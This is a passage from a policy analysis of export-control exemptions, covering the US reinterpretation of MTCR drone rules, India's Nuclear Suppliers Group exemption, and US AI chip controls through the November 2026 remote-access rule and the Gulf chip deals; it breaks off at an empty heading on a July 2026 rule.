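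Ford blamed the failure on "foot-dragging by some" and complained that one "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could hold up any reform. He did not name the country but presumably meant Russia, which is a member.

The United States then decided to review each sale of a slower drone on its merits instead of presuming against it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of dual-use goods, wrote in *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) that the country was using its "national discretion" as a member of the MTCR. The presumption would still apply if the buyer intended to use the drone to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or might divert it to that purpose.

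The speed limit of 800 kilometres an hour covers surveillance and attack drones such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk, but not cruise missiles. The bureau expected only about 20 more licence applications a year, because few American commercial drones were that large. The State Department, which licenses military drones, adopted the same policy.

President Biden kept this policy and, in a January 2025 memorandum, extended the flexibility to other systems. Officials could now support exports of some Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to "certain partners with strong export control systems". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) does not list these partners but mentions AUKUS. The memorandum kept the ban on exporting complete production facilities and the general policy against supporting Category I military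 missile programmes in countries outside the MTCR. Van Diepen nevertheless thinks the memorandum overturned a traditional American ban on Category I exports to non-members.

The State Department did not name any buyers when it began to treat large drones like fighter aircraft in September 2025. Besides Saudi Arabia, Reuters mentioned Eastern European countries and the United Arab Emirates, the latter of which the United States has now removed from a list of countries of missile concern. These governments had struggled to buy the best American drones even after the 2020 change, so the MTCR's presumption of denial had not been the only obstacle. Kuramitsu (2025) notes in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that the United States had not been supplying large drones to Ukraine, an MTCR member, for fear that enemy forces would capture the technology.

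The changes in 2026 concerned less capable drones. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) let companies ship some long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close partners under a licence exception, a standing permission that replaces individual licences. The law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that in August the bureau removed the licence requirement for most destinations for many civilian drones that can fly for less than three hours and less than 300 kilometres.

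Neither rule eased controls on drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Even so, the licence exception departs somewhat from the MTCR's approach. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, the guidelines call for case-by-case review of Category II exports. Under the exception, officials no longer review each shipment beforehand, but exporters must give notice of shipments and report them, and only close partners qualify.

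### Were drones ever the rule's target?

Ford argued that the founders of the MTCR wanted to stop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, but that by 2020 many drones met the 1987 definition without posing that threat. In his view, the rule was shifting sales to suppliers outside the MTCR who asked fewer questions. He also maintained that the United States was following the guidelines, because a presumption is not a ban. He compared it to the presumption of innocence, which a prosecutor can overcome with evidence.

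It is hard to argue that the founders overlooked drones, because Category I explicitly includes "target drones" and "reconnaissance drones", in a passage that Ford himself quotes. Senator Robert Menendez also pointed out that the members had adopted strict controls on advanced drones at American urging, according to WIC News' *US eases export rules on drone sales to allies*. Ford's comparison with criminal trials also has a weakness, because a court decides whether the evidence against one defendant is strong enough, while the United States overcame the presumption for a whole class of drones before knowing who would buy them.

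Ford's argument about the danger was better supported. The Congressional Research Service cites RAND studies from 2014 and 2018 that played down critics' worry that a buyer could turn a large drone into a cruise missile. A slow drone is also a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon, since air defences can shoot it down more easily. Some analysts wanted the United States to go further. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* called the 2025 change modest and argued that spreading American missiles and drones to selected countries could improve security.

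The stronger objection is that other suppliers might loosen their own controls. Van Diepen warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could help justify relaxing it for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, because armed forces also increasingly use those in ordinary warfare. After the 2025 memorandum he added that other governments could use their own "national discretion" to supply America's adversaries, perhaps by describing missile technology as space technology. Russia, for example, could announce that a certain class of missile posed no nuclear threat and sell it to Iran. The United States could dispute that judgement, but would find it harder to argue that Russia had no right to make it.

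### Which kind of special treatment lasts longer?

A negotiated exemption is harder to undo than a reinterpretation, which a president can withdraw without asking any other government. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could withdraw India's exemption only by consensus. That exemption has lasted 18 years, although the 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing narrowed it slightly.

No president has yet reversed the drone policy of 2020. It survived a change of party in the White House, and both later administrations expanded it. American manufacturers benefit from it, and the buyers are governments that Washington wants as partners. Successive American presidents likewise gave South Korea more freedom, and none took any back.

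The difference matters more to a buyer that depends on continuing supplies. India could still buy fuel from Kazakhstan and Canada when American companies failed to sell it reactors, because the exemption applied to every supplier. A country that buys American drones under the new policy gets no easier access to other MTCR members' drones. If the United States reversed the policy, the buyer would keep its aircraft but might not be able to buy spare parts or more drones.

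## Why do some states obtain exemptions while others do not?

India and Pakistan both built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and sought access to civilian nuclear trade, but only India obtained an exemption. Possible explanations are India's usefulness against China, the size of its market, a wish to bring it under some rules, the power of its American sponsor, and its record of keeping nuclear technology to itself. All five apply to India, so distinguishing between them requires other cases.

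### What each explanation predicts

If governments grant exemptions to strengthen a country against a rival, the recipients should share that rival with the sponsor, and the timing should follow changes in the rivalry more than changes in the recipient's conduct. According to *Faulty Promises* (Perkovich, 2005), the few American officials who designed the India deal believed the United States needed to mobilise states around China to balance its power, and thought a stronger Indian nuclear arsenal would help.

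Ordinary nuclear trade follows a similar pattern. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and democracies favoured other democracies. The paper found very little evidence that concern about proliferation determined which countries got help.

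If commercial gain is the main motive, exemptions should go to the largest markets, and the governments with the most to sell should lobby hardest. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) found no support for economic motives behind sensitive nuclear assistance, the kind that helps a country make weapons. But this finding is weaker evidence about deals like India's, because a government that would never sell such help may still be eager to sell power reactors.

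If exemptions are meant to bring outsiders under some rules, they should go mainly to states that can make or spread the technology themselves, and their terms should add real obligations. In *Why the US-India Nuclear Accord is a Good Deal*, Paul and Shankar (2007) make this case for India, arguing that a rising power with no place in the system will try to undermine it, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no way to admit a state that built nuclear weapons after 1967.

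If the sponsor's power decides who gets an exemption, an applicant with a strong sponsor should do better than a similar applicant with a weak one. There is some evidence that powerful states can influence other suppliers. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets* reports that countries vulnerable to pressure from a superpower were less likely to provide sensitive nuclear assistance between 1951 and 2000. That pressure discouraged exports, while a sponsor has to persuade other states to permit them, but it can use the same leverage.

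If states earn exemptions through a good nonproliferation record, those that have not spread weapons technology should obtain them regardless of who sponsors them. Paul and Shankar note that India never spread nuclear weapons technology, despite approaches from countries such as Libya, and argue that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea do not meet this standard. Perkovich objects to rewarding such restraint. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already required every state to control exports of this technology, whether or not it got anything in return.

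### Why an exit should have a price

Political scientists have studied the related question of why governments write exceptions into their agreements. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal assume that states design institutions to serve their own goals, and distinguish two kinds of flexibility. Adaptive flexibility deals with an unusual problem without changing the general rule, while transformative flexibility lets members renegotiate the rule. They expect states to want more flexibility when the future is uncertain, and less when an agreement has many members, because each change then takes more bargaining.

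An escape clause, the standard example of adaptive flexibility, lets a government suspend a promise without breaking or leaving the agreement. Most trade agreements have one because a government that lowers its tariffs cannot know which industries will later demand protection.

In a hypothetical trade agreement, a government loses one unit of political support if it keeps its promises in an ordinary year, ten if it keeps them in a year when a major industry is failing, and eight if it loses the agreement altogether. If there is no penalty for suspending its promises, the government will suspend them every year, and so will its partners, so the agreement achieves nothing. If the penalty is five units, the government will keep its promises in ordinary years, suspend them in the bad year and then return. If the penalty is twenty, it will quit in the bad year, because it loses less support by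 quitting than by either keeping its promises or suspending them.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, prove a general version of this result. They model two identical countries that trade repeatedly and face unpredictable political shocks at home. The countries first agree on a penalty for using the escape clause. Below a certain threshold, the agreement survives every shock, but governments use the clause more often the lower the penalty is. Above the threshold, a severe enough shock eventually destroys the agreement. The two countries therefore choose a moderate penalty. By accepting the penalty, a government shows that it intends to return to the agreement, and the other country tolerates the lapse because it may need the same relief later.

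The history of world trade rules supports the idea that governments use an exemption less often when using it is more burdensome. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Governments used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They could protect an industry with less burden by accusing foreign companies of dumping goods at unfairly low prices, and they did this more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. In the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, governments tried to encourage use of the escape clause instead by banning one of the less burdensome alternatives and suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years.

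### Do named exemptions fit this model?

CoCom members had reason to tolerate one another's requests to exempt individual sales, because they would soon make their own. Requesting an exception delayed the sale and let competitors examine the deal. These drawbacks were evidently not very serious, since members kept making requests and approved nearly all of them.

India's exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule fits Rosendorff and Milner's model of escape clauses poorly. The exemption has no end date, and it benefits a named state outside the group. The United States wanted a lasting change in its relations with India, not relief from a passing shock. In the model, the government that suspends its promise bears a penalty, but the suppliers that relaxed their rule for India gained a new market, while India made the promises. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons to qualify for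 the same trade got nothing new.

The exemption is closer to transformative flexibility, because it permanently changed which countries the rule covers, although the suppliers never renegotiated the rule for everyone. Rosendorff and Milner also leave the case of unequal countries to later research, and inequality was central in Vienna, where the United States had far more influence than Ireland.

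Their point about the effort required still helps to explain what governments did. A formal exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group is very hard to obtain, as India's three-year effort showed. Governments found easier routes. For example, China claimed that its reactor sales to Pakistan were grandfathered, and the United States reinterpreted the missile rule for drones. Koremenos and colleagues warn that states have an incentive to read exceptions more broadly than the drafters intended. Making formal exemptions hard to get therefore does little to protect a rule if members can get around it by interpreting it themselves.

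### Successes and failures compared

Not all of these six cases are exemptions from a regime's rule. The UAE already met the suppliers' conditions, South Korea's missile limits came from an agreement with the United States, and China applied to join the MTCR.

| Case and result | Sponsor | Rival being balanced | Commercial stake | Price paid | Could others veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China in CoCom, 1980–85: easier access | United States | Soviet Union | Large: computers and other equipment | Assurances of civilian use | Yes |
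| India, 2008: exemption | United States | China | Large: reactors and fuel | Safeguards on eight more reactors, and policy promises | Yes |
| Pakistan, since 2008: no exemption | China, without a formal request | India | Chinese reactor sales | Nothing agreed | Yes |
| UAE, 2009: nuclear trade with the United States | United States | No obvious one | Reactors and fuel | No enrichment or reprocessing | No |
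| South Korea, 2001–21: missile limits raised, then ended | United States | North Korea | Minor | Export controls, and limits on its own missiles until 2021 | Only over MTCR membership |
| China's MTCR application, 2004: not admitted | None | None | Minor | A control list and earlier promises | Yes |

Balancing best explains which states found a powerful sponsor, and when. China resisted checks on its computers in the 1970s but got better terms once the United States saw it as a partner against the Soviet Union. India's record on nuclear exports changed little between 1998, when the United States punished it for testing nuclear weapons, and 2005, when Bush offered it nuclear trade. South Korea's largest increase in permitted missile range before the limits ended came after North Korea attacked it in 2010.

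Ideas may have mattered too. Mario Carranza compares several theories of the American reversal on India and finds two most useful: defensive realism, which explains policy by the search for security, and constructivism, which explains it by ideas and identities. American officials regarded India as a natural partner partly because it was a democracy, though that cannot have been why they favoured China in 1980.

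Balancing also helps to explain why India conceded less than the UAE. A sponsor that wants a stronger partner has little reason to demand restraint. Perkovich quotes no official on this point, but a "well-placed observer" told him that the Americans chose not to ask India to stop making bomb material because they wanted it to build a bigger arsenal.

Balancing against China cannot explain why the other members agreed. Ireland and New Zealand did not need India's help for that but gave way under pressure. Koremenos and colleagues expect the states that matter most to an institution to demand more control over it. The suppliers' rules gave the United States no more formal control than Ireland, so it had to use its influence outside them. Commercial interests made some members easier to persuade, especially France and Russia.

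India's nonproliferation record gave hesitant governments a reason to accept its exemption and refuse one to Pakistan. It is hard to say how much the record mattered by itself, because Pakistan had both a worse record and a sponsor that never formally requested an exemption. China's record was doubtful too, and it had no sponsor when it applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime.

The wish to bring outsiders under some rules explains the results least well. It would have favoured Pakistan and, above all, China's application to join the MTCR, since China makes and exports the goods that the regime controls. But membership would also have given China a veto, so members had a reason to reject its application that would not apply to an exemption.

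The most likely explanation is that rivalry determines which states a powerful government sponsors, and that government's power determines whether a group that decides by consensus will agree. A good record and the prospect of sales make agreement easier. This explanation rests on six cases, chosen because they are well known. Requests that officials quietly discouraged may have left no public trace, and Sweden and Switzerland hid their arrangements with the United States. Well-known cases probably over-represent states with powerful sponsors, because those states cause the biggest disputes. Fuhrmann's much larger sample reduces this problem, but it covers ordinary cooperation agreements and ends eight years before India's exemption.

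### Is it fair to bend a rule for one state?

Critics of the India deal argued that a rule loses authority when its makers relax it for their friends. *Global Implications of the U.S.-India Deal* (Perkovich, 2010) points out that the suppliers still expected every other state to follow the rules from which they had exempted India. While keeping its nuclear weapons, India got the technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had offered in return for giving them up, which made the treaty look like a worse bargain to everyone who had accepted it.

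The loss of authority also matters when governments confront an adversary. Paul and Shankar quote Robert Einhorn's warning that Iranians were already asking why they should give up enrichment when India, which had rejected the treaty, was getting nuclear cooperation. Perkovich suggested in 2005 that China might demand similar favours for its friends.

According to Perkovich, the American officials behind the deal thought that the rules wrongly treated good and bad actors alike, and that insisting on equal treatment wasted time because the bad actors would cheat anyway. But suppliers disagree about who the good actors are, and a government can change after it has received the technology. A common rule gives suppliers some protection against both problems.

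Paul and Shankar argue more convincingly that a uniform rule does not constrain a capable state that rejects it. Three decades of restrictions had not stopped India from building weapons. India limited its nuclear technology exports by choice, so a later government could have reversed that policy. Paul and Shankar wanted to bind India by agreement while it was still willing. ElBaradei (2006), in *Rethinking Nuclear Safeguards*, likewise warned that safeguards would become obsolete without new approaches.

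This is a good argument against leaving the old rule unchanged, but it does not justify any particular set of terms. An analysis from the Federation of American Scientists argued that bringing India in had no advantage unless the deal also served other non-proliferation goals, and that the deal did not meaningfully limit India's production of weapons material. Paul and Shankar cite China as a dissatisfied power that others successfully brought into the international order, but also say it supplied nuclear materials to Pakistan after joining the treaty in 1992.

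Some supporters accepted that the exemption could do damage. Outlook India's *A Good Deal* concedes that it might weaken the norm on nuclear trade but argues that suppliers could limit the harm by framing the exemption carefully. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *A Realist Case for Conditioning the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* also sees a strong case for changing the rules to include India, Pakistan and Israel. But it calls for conditions on India's weapons programme, arguing that rewarding India without them would make nuclear weapons seem more valuable to other countries.

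Many governments did not consider the old rule fair. Perkovich observed in September 2005 that no developing country had denounced the American plan. He thought they cared more about the gap between rich and poor countries than about punishing India, especially since the nuclear-weapon states were doing little to disarm. Brazil and South Africa's support for India in 2008 is consistent with this. If these countries already saw the rule as a way for powerful states to keep technology from poor ones, enforcing it strictly against India would not have given it much more authority with them.

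Perkovich proposed a compromise that would let suppliers sell India fuel but not new reactors, and suggested considering the same terms for other countries. This would have preserved a benefit for states that accepted full-scope safeguards. It would also have given India most of what it has gained from the exemption so far, since fuel has mattered much more than foreign reactors. But Singh wanted to end India's nuclear isolation and would probably have refused an offer that kept part of it.

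## How do today's AI chip controls sort countries?

Every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group must consent to an exemption from its rules, but no such group controls AI chips. The controls are mainly American rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change by publishing a notice. Some allies back them with their own laws. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, have required licences for more types of chipmaking equipment since 2023. A country that wants easier access therefore bargains with Washington alone. It doesn't need other suppliers' votes, but they can't protect it if Washington reverses its decision.

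### How American rules reach chips made abroad

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has most of its chips made in Taiwan. A chip can travel from there to a Malaysian data centre without entering the United States, but BIS still claims the right to license the sale under its foreign direct product rules, which cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on such inputs, so the rules cover almost all leading AI chips. BIS also claims authority over foreign goods with enough American content. The threshold is 25 per cent for goods re-exported to India from a third country, according to Steptoe's *Commerce Department Eases Certain Export Controls on India*.

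Common chip rules are difficult to agree on through the Wassenaar Arrangement because Russia is a member and can block new controls. Agreement became much harder after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the year the United States introduced its main chip controls. Under its founding terms, Wassenaar is not directed against any state, whereas the chip controls are aimed largely at China. Taiwan is also not a member.

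Even if Wassenaar's members agreed, each could still approve its own sales to China. The United States wanted a much stricter rule, and its hold over chip design and chipmaking tools let it impose one without the other members.

### Groups, licences and exceptions

An American exporter works out whether it needs a licence in three steps. It first finds the product on BIS's control list, which gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. It then looks up the destination on a chart, where an X under any of those reasons means the sale needs a licence. Finally, it checks whether a licence exception lets it ship without one. For AI chips, BIS has added further rules that depend on who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with the chips.

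Licence exceptions depend largely on country groups. Groups A:1 to A:4 roughly follow membership of the four regimes, but BIS decides whom to count. In 2018 it left Malta, Russia and Ukraine out of its Wassenaar group and China out of its Nuclear Suppliers Group list, although each belonged to the regime in question. Countries in A:5 have the widest access to an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, and those in A:6 have narrower access. The D groups are for countries that raise particular concerns. China is in D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo.

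BIS can also approve a particular company as a validated end user, which lets the company receive specified goods without a licence for each shipment. Officials can therefore ease controls for one buyer without easing them for every buyer in the country.

India moved up through this system in stages. In January 2017, BIS adopted a policy of generally approving licences to export goods to India if it controlled them only for national security or regional stability reasons. Baker McKenzie's *US BIS Implements Additional Phase of India-U.S. Export Control Cooperation* (2017) adds that validated end users in India could use the goods for both military and civilian purposes.

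In August 2018 BIS moved India from A:6 to A:5, making it the 37th country in the most favoured group. The notice in the Federal Register (2018) justifies the move by citing India's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its membership of three of the four regimes. China was blocking India's entry to the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but could not block a change to an American country group. BIS also removed one of the X marks against India on its chart, so many goods under national security controls no longer needed a licence. It kept the marks for the main nuclear and missile controls.

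India's upgrade had more symbolic than commercial value. *U.S.-India Tech Partnership Through the Lens of U.S. Export Controls* (Bhandari, 2024) reports that companies used the new status for only about $7.7 million of trade in 2022. Of about $47 billion in American exports to India that year, all licence exceptions together covered $444.2 million and individual licences another $187.4 million.

Bhandari suggests that many companies did not know the rules or found them too complicated, and that others may not have applied for licences because they expected a refusal. Another reason is that little was left to liberalise, since the share of American exports to India that needed a licence had already fallen from 25 per cent in 1999 to 0.1 per cent in 2008.

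### Easier terms for countries with matching controls

In 2024 the United States gave easier treatment to several groups of countries that had adopted controls similar to its own. This resembled CoCom's arrangements with cooperating states, except that the United States alone decided who qualified.

In September BIS introduced new controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and other advanced technologies. It created a licence exception for countries that had put equivalent controls on the same items, and published a table showing which countries qualified for which items. Governments that could not get a new control adopted through Wassenaar could adopt it separately and keep trading with one another. Buyers in a country that refused would need licences, but would not lose access entirely.

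The December 2024 rules on chipmaking tools instead excluded exports from certain countries. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that BIS extended its authority to more foreign-made goods, including chipmaking equipment. Parts of this extension did not cover equipment exported from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, so Dutch officials, for example, continued to decide on sales by the Dutch toolmaker ASML. South Korea and Taiwan did not get the same exclusion. An excluded government has a good reason to keep its controls close to the American ones, because BIS can remove it from the list of excluded countries.

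Australia and the United Kingdom got the broadest terms, though for weapons, not AI chips. Congress had required the State Department to confirm that both countries had export controls comparable to America's. From September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the three countries could exchange most defence goods without individual licences. The exemption excluded a list of especially sensitive technologies. Bhandari notes that the relaxations linked to AUKUS have not included India.

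### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Until then, its controls on AI chips had covered China and some other countries of concern, along with companies based in embargoed countries. The new rule required a licence for sales almost anywhere, but granted exceptions that in effect divided countries into three tiers.

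The top tier contained 18 allies and partners, which could buy as many chips as they wanted. The bottom tier contained the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, and BIS would normally refuse their applications. Every other country was in the middle tier. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the aim was to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the most advanced AI models and to leave fewer surplus chips that could reach China.

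Countries in A:5, the most favoured country group, were not guaranteed a place in the top tier. India, which was upgraded to A:5 in 2018, fell into the middle tier, as did fellow members Poland and the Baltic states. Taiwan was in the top tier without being in A:5. CSIS attributes India's placement to its history of non-alignment and suspects that Washington left some allies out of the top tier because it doubted their export enforcement.

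A country in the middle tier received a fixed allocation of computing power to last until the end of 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measured it in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The allocation was 790 million TPP, or 49,901 H100s. BIS would presume in favour of licence applications until a country reached its allocation, and refuse them after that (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025).

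A government could double its chip allocation by signing an agreement with the United States. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the country had to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones.

### What the rule would have meant for India

*Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (Sahu and Rao, 2025) describes for Indian policymakers several ways India could have obtained chips.

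| Route | Limit, in H100s | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 a year for each company | Notice to BIS |
| Country allocation | About 50,000 in total until the end of 2027 | A licence for each sale |
| Allocation with a US–India agreement | About 100,000 in total until the end of 2027 | Policies aligned with Washington's |
| Approved Indian company | 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 | Strict security, and no dependence on Chinese suppliers |
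| Approved US or allied company | Up to 7 per cent of its AI chips worldwide | Most of its chips stay in the United States and allied countries |

Small orders and purchases by approved companies did not count towards the national allocation. One approved Indian company could therefore have installed more than three times as many chips as the doubled national allocation allowed. The cap looks less severe than the figure of 50,000 suggests, because it mainly limited buyers that BIS had not vetted.

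But approval would have been hard to get. An Indian company had to satisfy four American government departments, and BIS "strongly encouraged" it to obtain an assurance between the two governments first. Sahu and Rao thought the US government was unlikely to approve a company for so much computing power without one. A US–India agreement would therefore have mattered more for getting Indian companies approved than for the extra 50,000 chips.

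India was not close to its limit, since its national AI programme planned to install between 10,000 and 18,000 chips. But the limit would have become tighter as chips improved. An allocation of 50,000 H100s would have covered about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,000 of the GB300s that followed. India's total computing power would have been the same with any of these, while companies in the United States could have kept installing newer chips without a national cap, so India would have fallen further behind them.

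CSIS accepted that officials could not check every data centre and that limiting the overall supply might help. But it feared that capable countries in the middle tier would resent depending on Washington's goodwill, and might build their own AI systems or turn to open models, many of them Chinese. It expected Malaysia to lose the most. Analysts had projected that Malaysia's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. Parts of the Middle East and Central Asia stood to gain, because buyers there had previously needed a licence for every chip and could now place small orders without one.

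Nobody found out who was right, because the rule was never enforced.

### What remained after May 2025

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Shortly before that date, after industry and foreign governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the new requirements and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The administration began negotiating large chip sales with individual governments, including those of the Gulf states.

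The tiers and caps no longer applied in practice, but the text of the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. This caused confusion because BIS had moved some older controls into the same section in January 2025. One of them, from November 2023, required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country, wherever the company operated. It therefore covered a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore as well as its head office.

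Some exporters seem to have assumed that BIS had stopped enforcing this requirement too. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance stating that the requirement had been in force throughout (Mondaq, 2026). The guidance temporarily let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had. It also reminded companies how to report their own violations, perhaps because BIS suspected that some had shipped chips illegally in the meantime.

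The 2023 requirement had a large gap because it applied to the chips and not to their use. A Chinese company that could not buy chips for its subsidiary in Malaysia could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre over the internet. BIS had issued opinions in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both opinions came long before anyone needed tens of thousands of chips to train an AI model.

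### The rule of November 2026

BIS finally replaced the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. It had published the text three days earlier, amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of buying Nvidia chips and sending them on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

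The new rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all of which had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the reason as a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules.

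Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new country licence, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption makes sense if officials trust American companies more and can punish them more easily. It also gives those companies a commercial advantage, and a government that wants its own data centre industry may resent that advantage more than the licence requirement.

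The control on remote access applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. That is less than half of what a company could have bought under the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders.

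An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work among several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share resources. If an operator starts renting the chips to Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, that change of use also needs a licence. Centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case.

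The results for a data centre in Malaysia depend on both its owner and its customers.

| Owner | Customers | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| American company | American or Malaysian | No licence, but the exporter must report |
| Malaysian company | American or Malaysian | Licence, because of the country |
| American company | Chinese AI developer above the threshold | Licence, because of the customer |
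| Malaysian company | Chinese AI developer above the threshold | Licence, because of both the country and the customer |
| Chinese company | Any | Licence, because of the country and the owner |

The remote-access control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. This exclusion will be hard to police because the same chips can be used to recommend videos and to develop AI models. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, does both, and CSIS reported that it was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. The rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, but a customer can change what it runs much faster than an inspector can check.

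BIS also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the numbers that store what an AI model has learned. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and a licence exception for chip manufacturing. It restored the older licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

India is not in any of those groups or among the five newly listed countries, so exporters generally do not need a licence to sell advanced chips to Indian companies, just as they did not before January 2025. In less than two years, India went from uncapped access to a planned cap of 50,000 H100s and back. It signed no agreement in that time, and it has none that would stop the commerce secretary from adding it to the list.

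### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Singapore's first concern was its reputation. The government said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day, Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said Singapore wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses and was discussing the scope of the rule with American officials.

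Singapore and the United States are both investigating Megaspeed, but they have not always cooperated well. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American agencies did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026). If the complaint is accurate, Singapore could reasonably argue that Washington was penalising it for diversion that the two governments might have done more to catch together.

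Malaysia has more at stake in data centres, which have brought it nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that it told operators to comply with the American rules. On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips produced there by American companies could be exported only to the United States. But it would not accept terms that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

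The condition Anwar described concerns chips leaving Malaysia, while the November rule covers chips entering it, so the two governments are evidently negotiating over more than data centres. Malaysia can't ask a group of suppliers to overrule Washington, but it can offer or withhold cooperation on investment and enforcement. BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it.

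## What have individual governments obtained in AI chip deals?

Two Gulf states had already obtained approval for large purchases of AI chips, and a third was about to, when Singapore and Malaysia were asking Washington about its new restrictions on the same chips. The UAE obtained the largest concession, a change to US export rules that mentions it by name. Saudi Arabia and Qatar got permission to buy limited quantities. China got no comparable agreement, but in 2026 the United States began to consider some sales to China that it had previously refused by default.

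### The UAE's first approval

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced agreements to sell Saudi Arabia and the UAE tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI technology. The United States and the UAE also agreed on a framework for cooperating on AI and semiconductors, but exporters still had to apply to BIS for licences. The UAE was then in D:4, the country group for missile concerns, and BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to most countries in that group.

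The first large approval took another six months. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42, a state-linked technology company in Abu Dhabi, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Business Recorder estimated their cost at about $1 billion. G42 alone could now buy about 2.7 times as much computing power as the Diffusion Rule's national allocation would have allowed the whole UAE until the end of 2027.

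The UAE's ambassador in Washington credited "sustained engagement between both governments" in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025). He also listed Emirati investments in the United States, including data centres, chip factories and critical minerals.

### The rule of July 2026

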